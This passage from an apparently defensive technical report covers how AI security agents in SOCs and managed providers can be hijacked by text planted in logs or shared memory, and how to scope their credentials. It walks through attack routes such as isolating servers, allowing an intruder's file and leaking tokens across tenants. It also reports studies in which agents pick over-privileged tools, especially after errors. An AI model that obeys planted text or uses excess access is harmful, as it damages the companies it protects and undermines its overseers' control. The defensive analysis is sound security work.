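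After hijacking an agent, an intruder usually has to get it to read planted text again before he can do anything more, unless the first hijack left him something lasting, such as an exclusion.

### How Octo Tempest used security staff's accounts

Criminals have repeatedly used security staff's accounts to attack the companies where those staff work. The table lists what Octo Tempest did, according to Microsoft's 2023 profile of the group, and what a security agent would need for an intruder to get the same result by hijacking it.

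| What Octo Tempest did | What a hijacked agent would need |
|---|---|
| Turned off security products and features | Permission to change security settings |
| Allowed its own malicious tools | Permission to edit indicators or exclusions |
| Ran programs and stole files through EDR and device-management systems | Live response, or a tool for managing devices |
| Deleted security vendors' warning emails | A tool that edits mailbox rules |
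| Approved its own requests from a manager's account | Permission to approve requests |
| Joined, recorded and transcribed calls | Access to calls or their transcripts |

An agent might reasonably have some of the permissions in the first three rows. Allowing a ransomware hash, as happened in Microsoft's other Octo Tempest case, belongs in the second row. Few security agents need the access in the last three rows, but a stolen account often includes access to a mailbox and the team's chat.

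A vendor may email the SOC when someone turns off a protection. To hide its other changes, Octo Tempest added rules to security staff's mailboxes that automatically deleted such emails. A company that relies on these emails to catch changes by its agent should also send them somewhere that one analyst's account can't reach.

The fifth row matters for approval steps. Octo Tempest used a manager's stolen account to approve its own requests and get around the password-reset procedure. An approval step that stops a hijacked agent may therefore fail against an intruder who has stolen both the requester's and the approver's accounts.

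ITPro's *The Scattered Spider ransomware group is infiltrating Slack and Microsoft Teams* reports that members of the group also used fake identities to join calls about the response. ITPro's source is the joint government advisory, whose 2025 update draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025 (CISA, 2025). Microsoft recommends that responders talk over a separate channel. That would also keep their plans away from a hijacked agent, as long as nobody copies them into the case record.

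Microsoft suggests extra restrictions on using live response and editing allow lists for people and software that manage security products. These restrictions help against both a hijacked agent and a stolen account, because they limit what an intruder can do with the identity, however the intruder gained control of it.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, wrote that the scheme involved "a hijacked AI tool". Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that Binance's own phrase was "compromised internal AI tooling".

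Muncaster's account follows three engineers. In June, Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious advert and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool developers use to install software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they put Engineer B through a fake job interview and had him download an "assignment" to his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.

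On 20 October, the attackers used the internal AI tool from B's computer to break into two more computers, A's and Engineer C's. On A's computer, they found a token that let them deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On 29 October, they signed in to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A to deploy a container, and ran the script that started the theft. Within minutes, they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets.

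The published accounts don't name the AI tool, explain what it was for or list its permissions, and none of them calls it a security agent. They also don't mention planted text, so they don't show a hijack in the sense used here. The facts fit at least three explanations:

- The attackers used the tool as Engineer B, with access he already had. This would be much like using a stolen account.
- The tool had access to colleagues' computers that B lacked, and used it for the attackers. This would make it a confused deputy.
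- The attackers put something harmful into the tool, and A and C ran it.

Only the second would show that the tool's own permissions gave the attackers something they couldn't have got from B's account.

According to the timeline in Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the tool helped the attackers control two developers' computers, and nine days later they used stolen credentials against the service that approves wallet transactions. Constantin also writes that the attackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, which is a broader claim than her timeline supports.

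Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, takes a similar view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only new element. He says of the other steps, which include an overly broad deployment permission, "None of it required a model". Binance could have limited that permission whether or not it had an AI tool.

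Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal says he has no information that this happened at Binance. An analyst could face the same choice, so a SOC can't assume that the owner of a stolen account will report the theft. Segal suggests telling staff in advance that the company won't punish them for reporting a fake interview.

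The theft continued after Binance had detected it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

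### When an intruder would choose each route

Suppose an intruder wants the alert on the finance laptop closed. The invented company's agent already reads text from that laptop and closes alerts without approval, so the intruder only has to hijack it once. Stealing an analyst's account would take more work and might set off new alerts. Hijacking the agent suits an intruder who wants one simple action that the agent can take alone, especially if the company protects its analysts' accounts well.

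A stolen analyst account suits an intruder better than a hijacked agent if he wants to spend two weeks in the network, follow the investigation and start ransomware when few people are on duty. For that he needs to see results, change his plan and choose the moment. The account is also the better choice if the agent can only advise, or if the help desk resets passwords without checking who is calling.

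Whether the agent adds much risk therefore depends on how well the company protects its other accounts. Suppose that in a year, each of the six analysts' accounts has a 1% chance of theft, and an intruder has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁶ × 0.98, or about 7.7%. The table compares this with two changes the company could make. The figures are invented.

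| Accounts with response permissions | Chance of a stolen account | Chance of either, with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Six analysts, with stronger sign-in that cuts each risk to 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Two analysts | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The agent adds about two percentage points in each row. That is roughly a quarter of the total in the first row and more than three quarters in the second, because stronger sign-in protects the analysts' accounts but doesn't stop planted text from hijacking the agent. For a company that has secured its staff accounts well, the agent is therefore the larger remaining risk.

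The third row shows how an agent could reduce the overall risk. If it takes over enough work for the company to remove response permissions from four analysts, the total falls to 4.0%, below the 5.9% the company faced before it had an agent. The company has to actually remove those permissions, though, while keeping enough people who can act when the agent is off.

These percentages leave out the size of the harm. An intruder with a stolen account may be able to do much more than one who has hijacked an agent with one capped tool, so the company should multiply each percentage by the harm from that route, as in the damage estimate.

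### Using one to get the other

An intruder can also combine the two. Suppose he steals the account of a junior analyst who can write case notes but can't isolate servers. He writes a note saying that a domain controller is infected. The agent, which can isolate servers, reads the note and isolates the controller, and the EDR log shows the isolation under the agent's name. If the agent doesn't act, the intruder can see that in the case record and reword the note. Without the stolen account, he would lack this feedback, and his story would come from a less believable source.

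An attacker who steals a junior analyst's account gains less if the agent runs with the permissions of the analyst who asks it for help, because the junior analyst's permissions don't include isolating machines. The company should also have the agent's software check any claim of infection against the EDR data, even when the claim comes from a colleague's account.

An intruder might also use a hijacked agent to take over an analyst's account, by getting the agent to leak a working session token or reset the analyst's password to one he can learn. That hijack has to succeed only once, because afterwards he controls the account directly and no longer depends on the model. The company should therefore not let the agent reset analysts' passwords or read their session tokens.

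## Agents that serve many customers of one security provider

Many companies hire a managed security provider instead of staffing their own security operations center. Some of these providers now build agents to do this work. CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (2026) lists Kroll and Telefonica Tech among the firms building agents on its platform. If a provider's agent has permissions at several customers, an intruder who breaks into one customer may be able to use the agent to harm the others.

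### How a provider reaches its customers

Each customer normally has its own tenant, a separate environment inside a shared service such as Microsoft's cloud. A customer can give a provider access to its tenant in four common ways.

| Method | What the customer sets up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated role | Roles in its tenant for the provider's staff accounts | One stolen staff account may work in many tenants |
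| Approved application | Permissions for the provider's software, which runs without anyone signing in | One stolen application credential may work in every tenant that approved it |
| Assumable role | A role that the provider's cloud account can use through temporary credentials | The provider may open the wrong customer's account |
| Stored key | A long-lasting credential that the provider keeps | It works for anyone who copies it until someone replaces it |

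AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers not to give a provider long-term credentials and recommends an assumable role instead.

The provider's staff then work from one console. Microsoft offers one that covers many customers' incidents, alerts and log searches. A single search can cover several customers' tenants and return the results together, with a tenant ID on each row. Staff still need roles in each tenant. They can sort customers into groups, but this changes only which tenants the console shows, not which ones staff can access.

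### One provider's permission list

The permissions that Zscaler asks its customers to grant include several that would be valuable to an intruder.

| What the provider can do | Ordinary purpose | Possible misuse by a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a computer from Defender | Retire old devices | Stop Defender monitoring a computer in use |
| Manage every indicator in the tenant | Keep block and allow lists in order | Allow an intruder's file |
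| Use advanced live response | Clean up infected computers | Run scripts on them |
| Disable users in Entra and Active Directory together | Contain stolen accounts | Lock out the customer's administrators |

The list covers Zscaler's whole service, so it doesn't show which of these permissions an AI agent could use, if any.

Zscaler sells monitoring with or without active remediation. A customer who buys only monitoring gives Zscaler permission to view data in the Defender portal. Active remediation adds permissions for response actions and advanced live response, as well as Entra's Security Administrator role. But Zscaler publishes a single list of API permissions for both products, which includes permissions to isolate computers and to manage every indicator. A customer who wants only monitoring should ask whether the service works without these two permissions. The list also includes a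 narrower permission that lets Zscaler edit only the indicators it created.

### How harm crosses between customers

Suppose the invented company hires a provider with 79 other customers, and an intruder has broken into one of them, a furniture maker.

The attacker's simplest route to the invented company is through an agent identity that works in every tenant. He plants text in the furniture maker's logs, and the agent responds by isolating the invented company's domain controllers. If the model chooses both the tenant and the computer named in the request, and the agent's credentials are valid in all 80 tenants, the permission check doesn't stop the request. A credential that works only in the tenant where the alert arose would block it. Software outside the model has to choose that tenant from the alert's source, because planted text could influence the model's choice.

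Shared memory can carry the intruder's text from one customer to another even if the credentials are separate. Some agents save notes on past cases and retrieve the most similar ones for each new case. If the intruder convinces the agent that his remote-access program is approved maintenance, the agent might save that as a lesson and later use it to close an alert at the invented company. Information can also leak the other way if the agent retrieves notes about the invented company's unpatched servers while working for the furniture maker.

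*SMSR* (2026) cites an attack that planted entries in shared agent memory about 98% of the time, on agents running GPT-4 and Claude models. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that traced leaks between users to a shared memory pool, from which the agent retrieved other people's entries. Neither result comes from a security provider's agent.

A provider can keep customers' data apart by giving each customer a separate memory store, or by filtering out other customers' entries before the agent sees them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites similar advice from Amazon. The separation has to cover every way of reading the store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a memory service in live use and found that it kept tenants apart. Within a tenant, however, an agent that requested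 a memory by its identifier could read entries meant for other agents or groups. The operator fixed this during the study, but a provider that had registered all its customers as groups within one tenant would have been exposed to this flaw.

A shared rule can affect every customer, even those whose cases the agent never handles. Microsoft's console lets a provider copy detection rules, endpoint security policies and Sentinel automation rules from one tenant to many. Endpoint policies can contain antivirus exclusions, and automation rules can close incidents. The option to update all authorised tenants immediately is on by default. Microsoft limits each operation to 9,500 items (tenants multiplied by rules), which is still enough to copy 118 rules to each of 80 customers.

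Some limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do across customers. According to *New content types supported in multi-tenant content distribution* (tomasbeerthuis, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Sentinel blog, providers couldn't yet distribute automation rules that start playbooks, or alert tuning rules they had written themselves. The main limit is that copying a rule fails without permission to create rules in the receiving tenant. The provider should withhold that permission from the agent and have a person try each shared rule at one customer before releasing it to the rest.

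### The external identifier

Providers faced a confused-deputy problem in cloud services before they used AI agents. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains it with an invented provider, Example Corp, that monitors many customers' cloud accounts. Each customer creates a role that Example Corp's account is allowed to use, and gives Example Corp the role's name.

An attacker signs up with Example Corp and enters the victim's role name as his own. The name isn't secret, so he may have guessed it. Example Corp asks AWS for access to the role, and AWS grants it because the victim has authorized Example Corp to use it. The attacker can then reach the victim's account through Example Corp's service, much as Hardy's customer reached the billing file by typing its name.

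To prevent this, Example Corp generates a unique external ID for each customer. The victim's ID is 12345, and the victim sets its role to accept only requests that include that ID. When the attacker asks Example Corp to use the victim's role, Example Corp's software attaches the attacker's ID, 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The attacker can't change the ID because Example Corp controls it.

This fails if the provider lets customers choose or edit their IDs. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, an older survey of 90 vendors, found that 37% had not implemented the ID correctly. Another 15% implemented it correctly on screen, but their servers accepted an altered ID. Most of the vendors sold cloud security services. The vendors may have fixed these faults since, but a customer can check whether its provider's sign-up page allows the ID to be edited.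 AWS also advises providers to reject any role that works without the correct ID.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' cloud accounts, had a related flaw. According to Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, two SANS instructors reported in February 2024 that the flaw could disclose one customer's security findings to unauthorised outsiders under certain conditions. Microsoft rated it critical.

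An external ID doesn't protect a customer when an intruder misleads the agent inside the correct account. Suppose the provider's agent opens the invented company's account with the right ID, reads a log entry the intruder planted there and disconnects one of the company's servers. The ID check passes because the agent really is working for that company. An external ID also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the provider's own systems, because those systems attach the right ID to every request.

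### Attacks through providers, 2021 to 2026

Human intruders have repeatedly attacked companies through their providers' tools. The cases below indicate how many customers a failure at a provider can expose, but not how likely a hijack is, because none of them involved a hijacked security agent.

In the best-known case, from 2021, the REvil ransomware gang exploited a remote-management tool made by Kaseya (The Record, *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*). The gang compromised 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, about 1,500 other businesses, an average of 25 each.

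Two ransomware attacks in 2025 each began with the compromise of a single provider. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes an intruder who took over a provider's remote-management tool, reached several organisations and deployed ransomware. Bitdefender's *The Korean Leaks* traces a ransomware campaign against South Korea's financial sector to a compromised provider. That campaign had 28 victims.

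In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in N-central, a management tool that thousands of providers use. The flaw let them take full control of an N-central server, and every computer it managed, without a password. Microsoft linked the flaw to a wave of ransomware, but The Record's report doesn't include the total number of victims. In November, N-able, the tool's maker, took N-central offline after a researcher published more than 30 unpatched flaws (Arghire, 2026, *N-able Takes N-central Offline as Researcher Drops Over 30 Zero-Days*).

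The October 2026 attack on ConnectWise is the closest example of the problem of one identity that works everywhere. Customers had approved ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application in their Microsoft 365 tenants, and the intruders signed in with the application's stolen credentials. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the intruders used their own AI agents to try more than 2,250 tenants, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, one attempt at each of 80 customers would take less than two seconds, too fast for a warning from the first customer to help the rest.

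Microsoft didn't disclose how many tenants the intruders compromised. According to *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), the security company Huntress saw sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants. More than 300 of the sign-ins appeared to succeed, but some of those tenants no longer had the application, so the intruders may not have got access to them. In some tenants, the intruders' agents also changed the credentials of other applications. Microsoft warns that such changes can remain as a backdoor after the original application is secured.

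### A shared identity at 80 customers

Suppose all 80 customers are the size of the invented company, so the provider's agent covers 400,000 endpoints, of which 384,000 aren't servers. The agent can isolate non-server endpoints without approval or a cap, and a user loses two hours of work each time. An intruder hijacks the agent through an alert on one laptop.

| | One shared identity | One identity per customer | One short-lived identity per customer and case |
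|---|---|---|---|
| Customers within reach | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Endpoints it can isolate | 384,000 | 4,800 | 1 |
| Working hours lost | 768,000 | 9,600 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the provider's own software restricts the agent to the laptop under investigation. Defender's isolation permission covers every device in a tenant, so an agent with a separate Defender credential for each customer could still isolate any of that customer's devices, as in the middle column.

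A shared identity also exposes each customer to intrusions at the other 79. In the damage estimate, an attempt had a 1% chance of success. If an intruder at each of the 80 customers makes one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. With a shared identity, one success can affect all 80 customers, so the average number affected is about 44. With separate identities, the average is 0.8.

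The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because the same agent works for every customer. If the agent reads reported phishing emails, an intruder could send the same email to all 80 customers. Separate identities wouldn't prevent that, but the intruder would have to hijack the agent once for each customer.

At 1,000 alerts per customer, the provider would need 80,000 case identities a day, or about one a second, which software can issue automatically. The larger drawback is that the agent could no longer search all its customers' logs for signs of the same intruder, and that search is one reason to hire a provider. Ordinary software could run the search instead and return only the number of matches, so no customer's text would enter another customer's case.

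### Contract terms

The contract should state which actions the provider's agent can take alone and whom the provider has to tell. The invented company might agree to these terms:

| Event | Who approves | Whom the provider tells |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating an ordinary laptop | Nobody, up to an agreed cap | The customer's on-call contact, immediately |
| Isolating a server or disabling an administrator | A named person at the customer | That person, beforehand |
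| Adding an exclusion or a shared rule | Each affected customer | Each affected customer, beforehand |
| Suspecting that someone has hijacked the agent | No approval needed to stop it | Every customer the agent's identities could reach |

The contract should also specify what happens if the named person doesn't answer at 3 a.m., since waiting for approval gives an intruder more time. The customer should record approvals in its own system, because a hijacked agent might be able to forge one in the provider's. The provider's credentials should enforce the contract's limits, since a contract can't block a request.

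The duty to tell customers is useful only if the provider knows whom to tell. ConnectWise's chief technology officer told Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, that the company couldn't see into the tenants of its partners' customers, so the partners had to investigate for themselves. Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*, reports that one partner, Progressive Computing, took several hours to establish that the attack hadn't affected its customers. Huntress, rather than ConnectWise, alerted it to a customer that had a related product. A provider should keep a current list of every tenant its agent can enter and the agent's permissions in each, and give each customer a log of the agent's actions.

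The contract also needs to cover periods when the agent is off. ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup from 17 to 28 October, and more than 2,300 partners lost the service. If the provider in the example had to stop its agent everywhere, its analysts would have to handle another 72,000 alerts a day, 900 from each customer. Customers should know in advance which alerts someone will still read.

When the contract ends, the customer has to remove the provider's access. Praetorian found that customers often leave an AWS role behind after closing their account with a vendor, because the vendor can't delete it for them.

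## Scoping the agent's credentials

If an agent reads intruders' text, closes alerts and isolates computers under one credential, an intruder who hijacks it can do all three. The company can instead split the work among several identities and give each only the permissions it needs.

An agent's permissions tend to grow. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants more write access than the fixes require. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and separating the roles that read from the roles that make changes.

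### Triage, investigation and response identities

The invented company could divide its agent's permissions like this:

| System | Triage identity | Investigation identity | Response identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Read alerts and change their status | Read alerts and computers' activity | Isolate non-server endpoints |
| SIEM | Read and close incidents | Search the logs | None |
| Identity platform | None | Read accounts and sign-in records | Revoke sessions; disable ordinary accounts |

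Each identity needs its own running agent. If one model can call tools under all three identities, an intruder who hijacks that model gets everything in the table.

The company also has to control what the agents pass to one another. A response agent that reads the investigation agent's notes can pick up planted text from them, as in Parisel's graph of connected agents. Passing only fixed fields, such as an alert number and a verdict, prevents this. Ordinary software can then look up which computer the alert concerns and isolate it, so the response identity may not need a language model. An intruder could still influence the verdict but couldn't choose a different computer.

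### Setting the limits in each system

For each system, the company picks the smallest role, restricts it to a group of objects and decides when it ends.

In the EDR service, the response identity should only be able to isolate computers. Defender's API has a separate permission for this, which avoids granting the other permissions bundled into the Response (manage) role, but it covers every device. CrowdStrike says isolating a computer in Falcon requires the "Hosts: Write" permission, but a scripting guide hosted on Mintlify lists the same permission for hiding a computer from the console and suppressing its detections.

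CrowdStrike says Falcon's access tokens expire after 30 minutes, but software that holds the client ID and secret can get new ones. To end the agent's access, the company using the agent has to revoke those credentials or the permissions attached to them.

The triage identity has to close incidents in the SIEM, so in Sentinel it needs the Responder role. The investigation identity can use the Reader role, which can't add notes. Ordinary software could post the investigation agent's findings from an account used only for that purpose, which would also show readers that an agent wrote them. The company can restrict what each identity can read by dividing its logs among workspaces, which Microsoft lists among the boundaries for scoping permissions. Both identities work around the clock, so their roles can't expire after each task, but they could lapse every 90 days unless the owner renews them.

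In the identity platform, the response identity should be able to revoke sessions and disable ordinary accounts, but not reset passwords or edit sign-in policies. It should not be able to act on the accounts of the six analysts and three identity administrators, or on the emergency accounts. Entra can restrict some administrator roles to a chosen set of users, called an administrative unit. Microsoft has also added a role-based way for a SOC to disable compromised accounts. Whichever method the company uses, it should test the restriction by having the response identity try to disable a spare account set up like an analyst's.

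Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent until the customer writes a Conditional Access policy. A policy for agent identities doesn't cover user accounts created for agents, so a company that uses both needs to target each. Entra creates agent identities from a shared "blueprint". According to Compass Security, the blueprint holds the sign-in credentials, so an attacker who steals them may be able to use every identity created from it. The response identity should therefore have its own blueprint.

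The table shows limits that the company wants but these products can't express.

| Limit wanted | Product | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate laptops but not servers | Defender's API | Every device |
| Isolate a computer but not suppress its detections | CrowdStrike Falcon | Both |
| Block a file but never allow one | CrowdStrike Falcon | Both, on chosen groups of computers or all of them |
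| Add notes but not close incidents | Sentinel's ready-made roles | Both |

The third row comes from CrowdStrike's *Custom IOC*, which describes the platform's indicators.

To enforce any of these limits, the company has to put its own software between the agent and the product. That software holds the credential, accepts only the intended action and rejects targets outside the permitted group. A hijacked agent then can't use the rest of what the credential permits, although someone who steals the credential still can.

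### How much expiry helps

Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity stable and adding stronger permissions only for the length of a task. If the response identity isolates five computers a day and has permission to do so for ten minutes each time, that permission is active for 50 minutes a day, or about 3.5% of the time.

The permission becomes active when the company is handling a suspicious alert, which is when an agent is most likely to be reading an intruder's text, so expiry reduces the risk of a hijack by less than 96.5%. Expiry helps more against a stolen token, or against text the agent reads while no response is under way.

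Something outside the model also has to decide when to activate the permission. If an agent can get the permission by requesting it, planted text can make the agent send that request. The company's software could instead grant the permission only when the EDR service has raised a high-severity alert, and only for the computer in that alert.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a more flexible but still untested system. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others, up to a limit its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The system always forbids some combinations, such as being able to read untrusted text, read sensitive data and send data out at the same time.

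The design also records which permissions the agent held earlier in the session. If the agent has had access to both untrusted text and sensitive data, it can't gain an outbound channel in that session, even after its permission to read them has expired. This matters for a security agent because withdrawing access to the logs doesn't remove what the model has already read.

### Own, borrowed and delegated authority

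The company also has to decide whose authority the agent uses. The agent can have its own identity, borrow a user's account, or act on behalf of the analyst who made the request. In the last case, the agent should be able to do only what both it and the analyst are allowed to do.

| | Own identity | Borrowed account | On behalf of the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions available | The agent's | Everything the account's owner has | Those that both have |
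| A junior analyst asks for a forbidden action | The agent may do it | The agent may do it if the owner could | The service refuses |
| What planted text can use | The agent's permissions | All the owner's permissions | The shared permissions |
| An alert starts the work | Suitable | Runs in the name of someone who didn't ask | No analyst to act for |
| Name in the log | The agent | The owner | Should include both |

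An agent with its own identity can become a "confused deputy" if an employee, or someone using an employee's stolen account, gets it to use permissions that the employee doesn't have. The main advantage of a separate identity is that the company can limit the agent's permissions and disable the identity without locking out an employee.

An agent that borrows an account usually gets far more access than it needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant that uses its user's broad GitHub token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools in that repository. They also cite a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to publish copies of private ones.

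When the agent acts on behalf of an analyst, a junior analyst can't borrow the agent's stronger permissions, and the agent can't use a senior analyst's right to run scripts unless it has that right too. But if both the analyst and the agent can isolate servers, planted text can still lead the agent to isolate one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing a person's authority. It argues that each tool call needs its own check, which should consider where the content behind the request came from as well as who delegated the task.

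Most of a security agent's work starts automatically, without a request from anyone. At the example company, 1,000 alerts a day trigger the agent. It shouldn't act on behalf of the person whose activity caused the alert, who may be an intruder. It also shouldn't act on behalf of the administrator who installed it, because the administrator's broad permissions would hardly restrict it. For automatic work, the agent should use its own identities, each with narrow permissions. When an analyst asks for help, the agent can switch to acting on her behalf.

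The logs should record which arrangement applied. Microsoft warns that they may otherwise show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role.

### CrowdStrike's connector as an example

CrowdStrike's open-source connector, falcon-mcp, whose live-response tools are read-only, also gives agents access to many other parts of the Falcon platform. CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists 28 modules and the API permissions, called scopes, that each requires. Nineteen modules require at least one write scope. Four of them show what a security agent might receive:

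| Module | Write scopes cover | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| IOC | Custom indicators | Allow an intruder's file |
| Exclusions | Several kinds of detection exclusion | Hide an intruder's activity |
| Policies | Six kinds of policy for computers, including prevention | Weaken protection |
| Fusion SOAR | Automated workflows | Start a response that the agent couldn't carry out itself |

According to CrowdStrike's *Configuration*, the connector enables every module by default, leaves read-only mode off, and uses one client ID and secret for all of them. An administrator who accepts the defaults and grants every scope in the list gives the agent far more access than it needs to triage alerts.

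Choosing fewer modules isn't enough to limit the agent to searches, because enabling a module for its search tools also exposes its tools for making changes, according to CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp*. CrowdStrike's *IOC* lists one such tool in the IOC module, which can remove indicators in bulk. If the agent used it to remove the company's block entries, files that only those entries had stopped could run again.

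An administrator can control which tools the connector offers with three settings. Read-only mode removes every tool that makes changes, a deny-list removes named tools, and an allow-list adds named tools to the modules already enabled. If the administrator gives an allow-list but names no modules, the connector offers only the tools on that list. CrowdStrike's *CLI Commands* confirms that read-only mode and the deny-list always override the allow-list.

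The company could run two copies of the connector, each with its own client ID and secret. The investigation copy would run in read-only mode. The triage copy would have an allow-list containing search tools and a tool for updating alerts. The response identity wouldn't use the connector, because the company's own software would send isolation requests.

The company should limit the agent's credentials as well as its tools, in case someone steals the credentials. The Hosts module uses read and write scopes, but according to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*, searching for computers requires only the read scope, so the investigation copy can do without the write scope. Other modules may need a write scope even for jobs that sound read-only. For example, CrowdStrike lists a write scope for its SIEM module, which it describes as running searches. The company should test whether those searches work without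 the write scope.

Scopes can also separate permissions that the tools combine. The connector uses the same tools for all six kinds of policy, so a deny-list can't block changes to prevention policies alone. The company can block only those changes by withholding the write scope for prevention policies.

Upgrading the connector can change the permissions it requests. In an older version described by CrowdStrike, the Detections module needed only read access to alerts, but the current version also requests write access. The company should compare the old and new scopes before each upgrade and leave the existing credentials unchanged until someone has approved any differences.

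If an administrator makes the connector reachable over the network without setting an API key, anyone who can connect to it can call every tool with the company's credentials, without hijacking the agent. The connector logs a warning but still starts. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it.

In 2026 CrowdStrike moved development to a hosted product, CrowdStrike MCP, and by November the open-source connector was receiving only security and dependency fixes. The hosted version records activity in the Falcon audit log and uses the customer's existing Falcon roles, so the company has no separate set of permissions to maintain. But an agent with a broad Falcon role will still have broad access. Before moving its agents, the company should create narrow roles and check that the hosted version has the tools it needs. It lacks the Fusion SOAR module, for example.

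### How much narrower permissions reduce harm

In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how many tools they could remove before agents stopped completing their tasks. They used 325 simulated tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. Their software removed some of an agent's tools, reset the environment and ran the task again. From these trials, it learned to predict which sets of tools would be enough, then grouped similar tasks into roles. It chose a role from the task description before the agent started.

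The average number of tools available fell from 45.7 to 9.9. Task success fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The measured blast radius, which Luo and colleagues define as the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from one starting tool, fell from 100% to 15.9%. This doesn't mean that the possible damage fell by 84.1%.

Across 486 prompt-injection cases, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% when it had every tool available, compared with 6.1% under the narrower roles. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed permission to make changes.

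Usage logs can mislead someone reviewing permissions. In one task, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, it used a tool that could run any command. When the researchers removed that tool, the agent read the logs with a file-reading tool and succeeded about as often. Removing the file-reading tool cut success from 93% to 5%. The invented company could run the same kind of test on old alerts, withdrawing one permission at a time.

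A SOC may get worse results than the researchers did. They used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and real systems return more varied data than simulations do. They also built their software on the assumption that an attacker couldn't alter the task description. A security agent's task often starts with an alert that contains an intruder's text, so the company should choose the agent's role based on the alert's type and source.

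### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

An agent with several suitable tools doesn't reliably choose the one with the lowest privileges. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions.

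Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the weaker ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in another 35 after trying two weaker tools.

These figures show that an agent may use excess permissions during ordinary work, particularly when something fails. They don't measure hijacks, because no attacker took part. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably prevent this overuse. It made one model much safer on a test of harmful tasks, but raised its rate of choosing overly powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

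In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. They also tested telling the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose over-privileged tool selection fell most with the labels.

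| Help given | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried the three weaker tools first, then used a stronger one instead of retrying a weaker one. Labels of the same length that described response times didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, so the delay came from the information about privilege. Combining the labels with the instruction worked best on most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks safely with the instruction alone.

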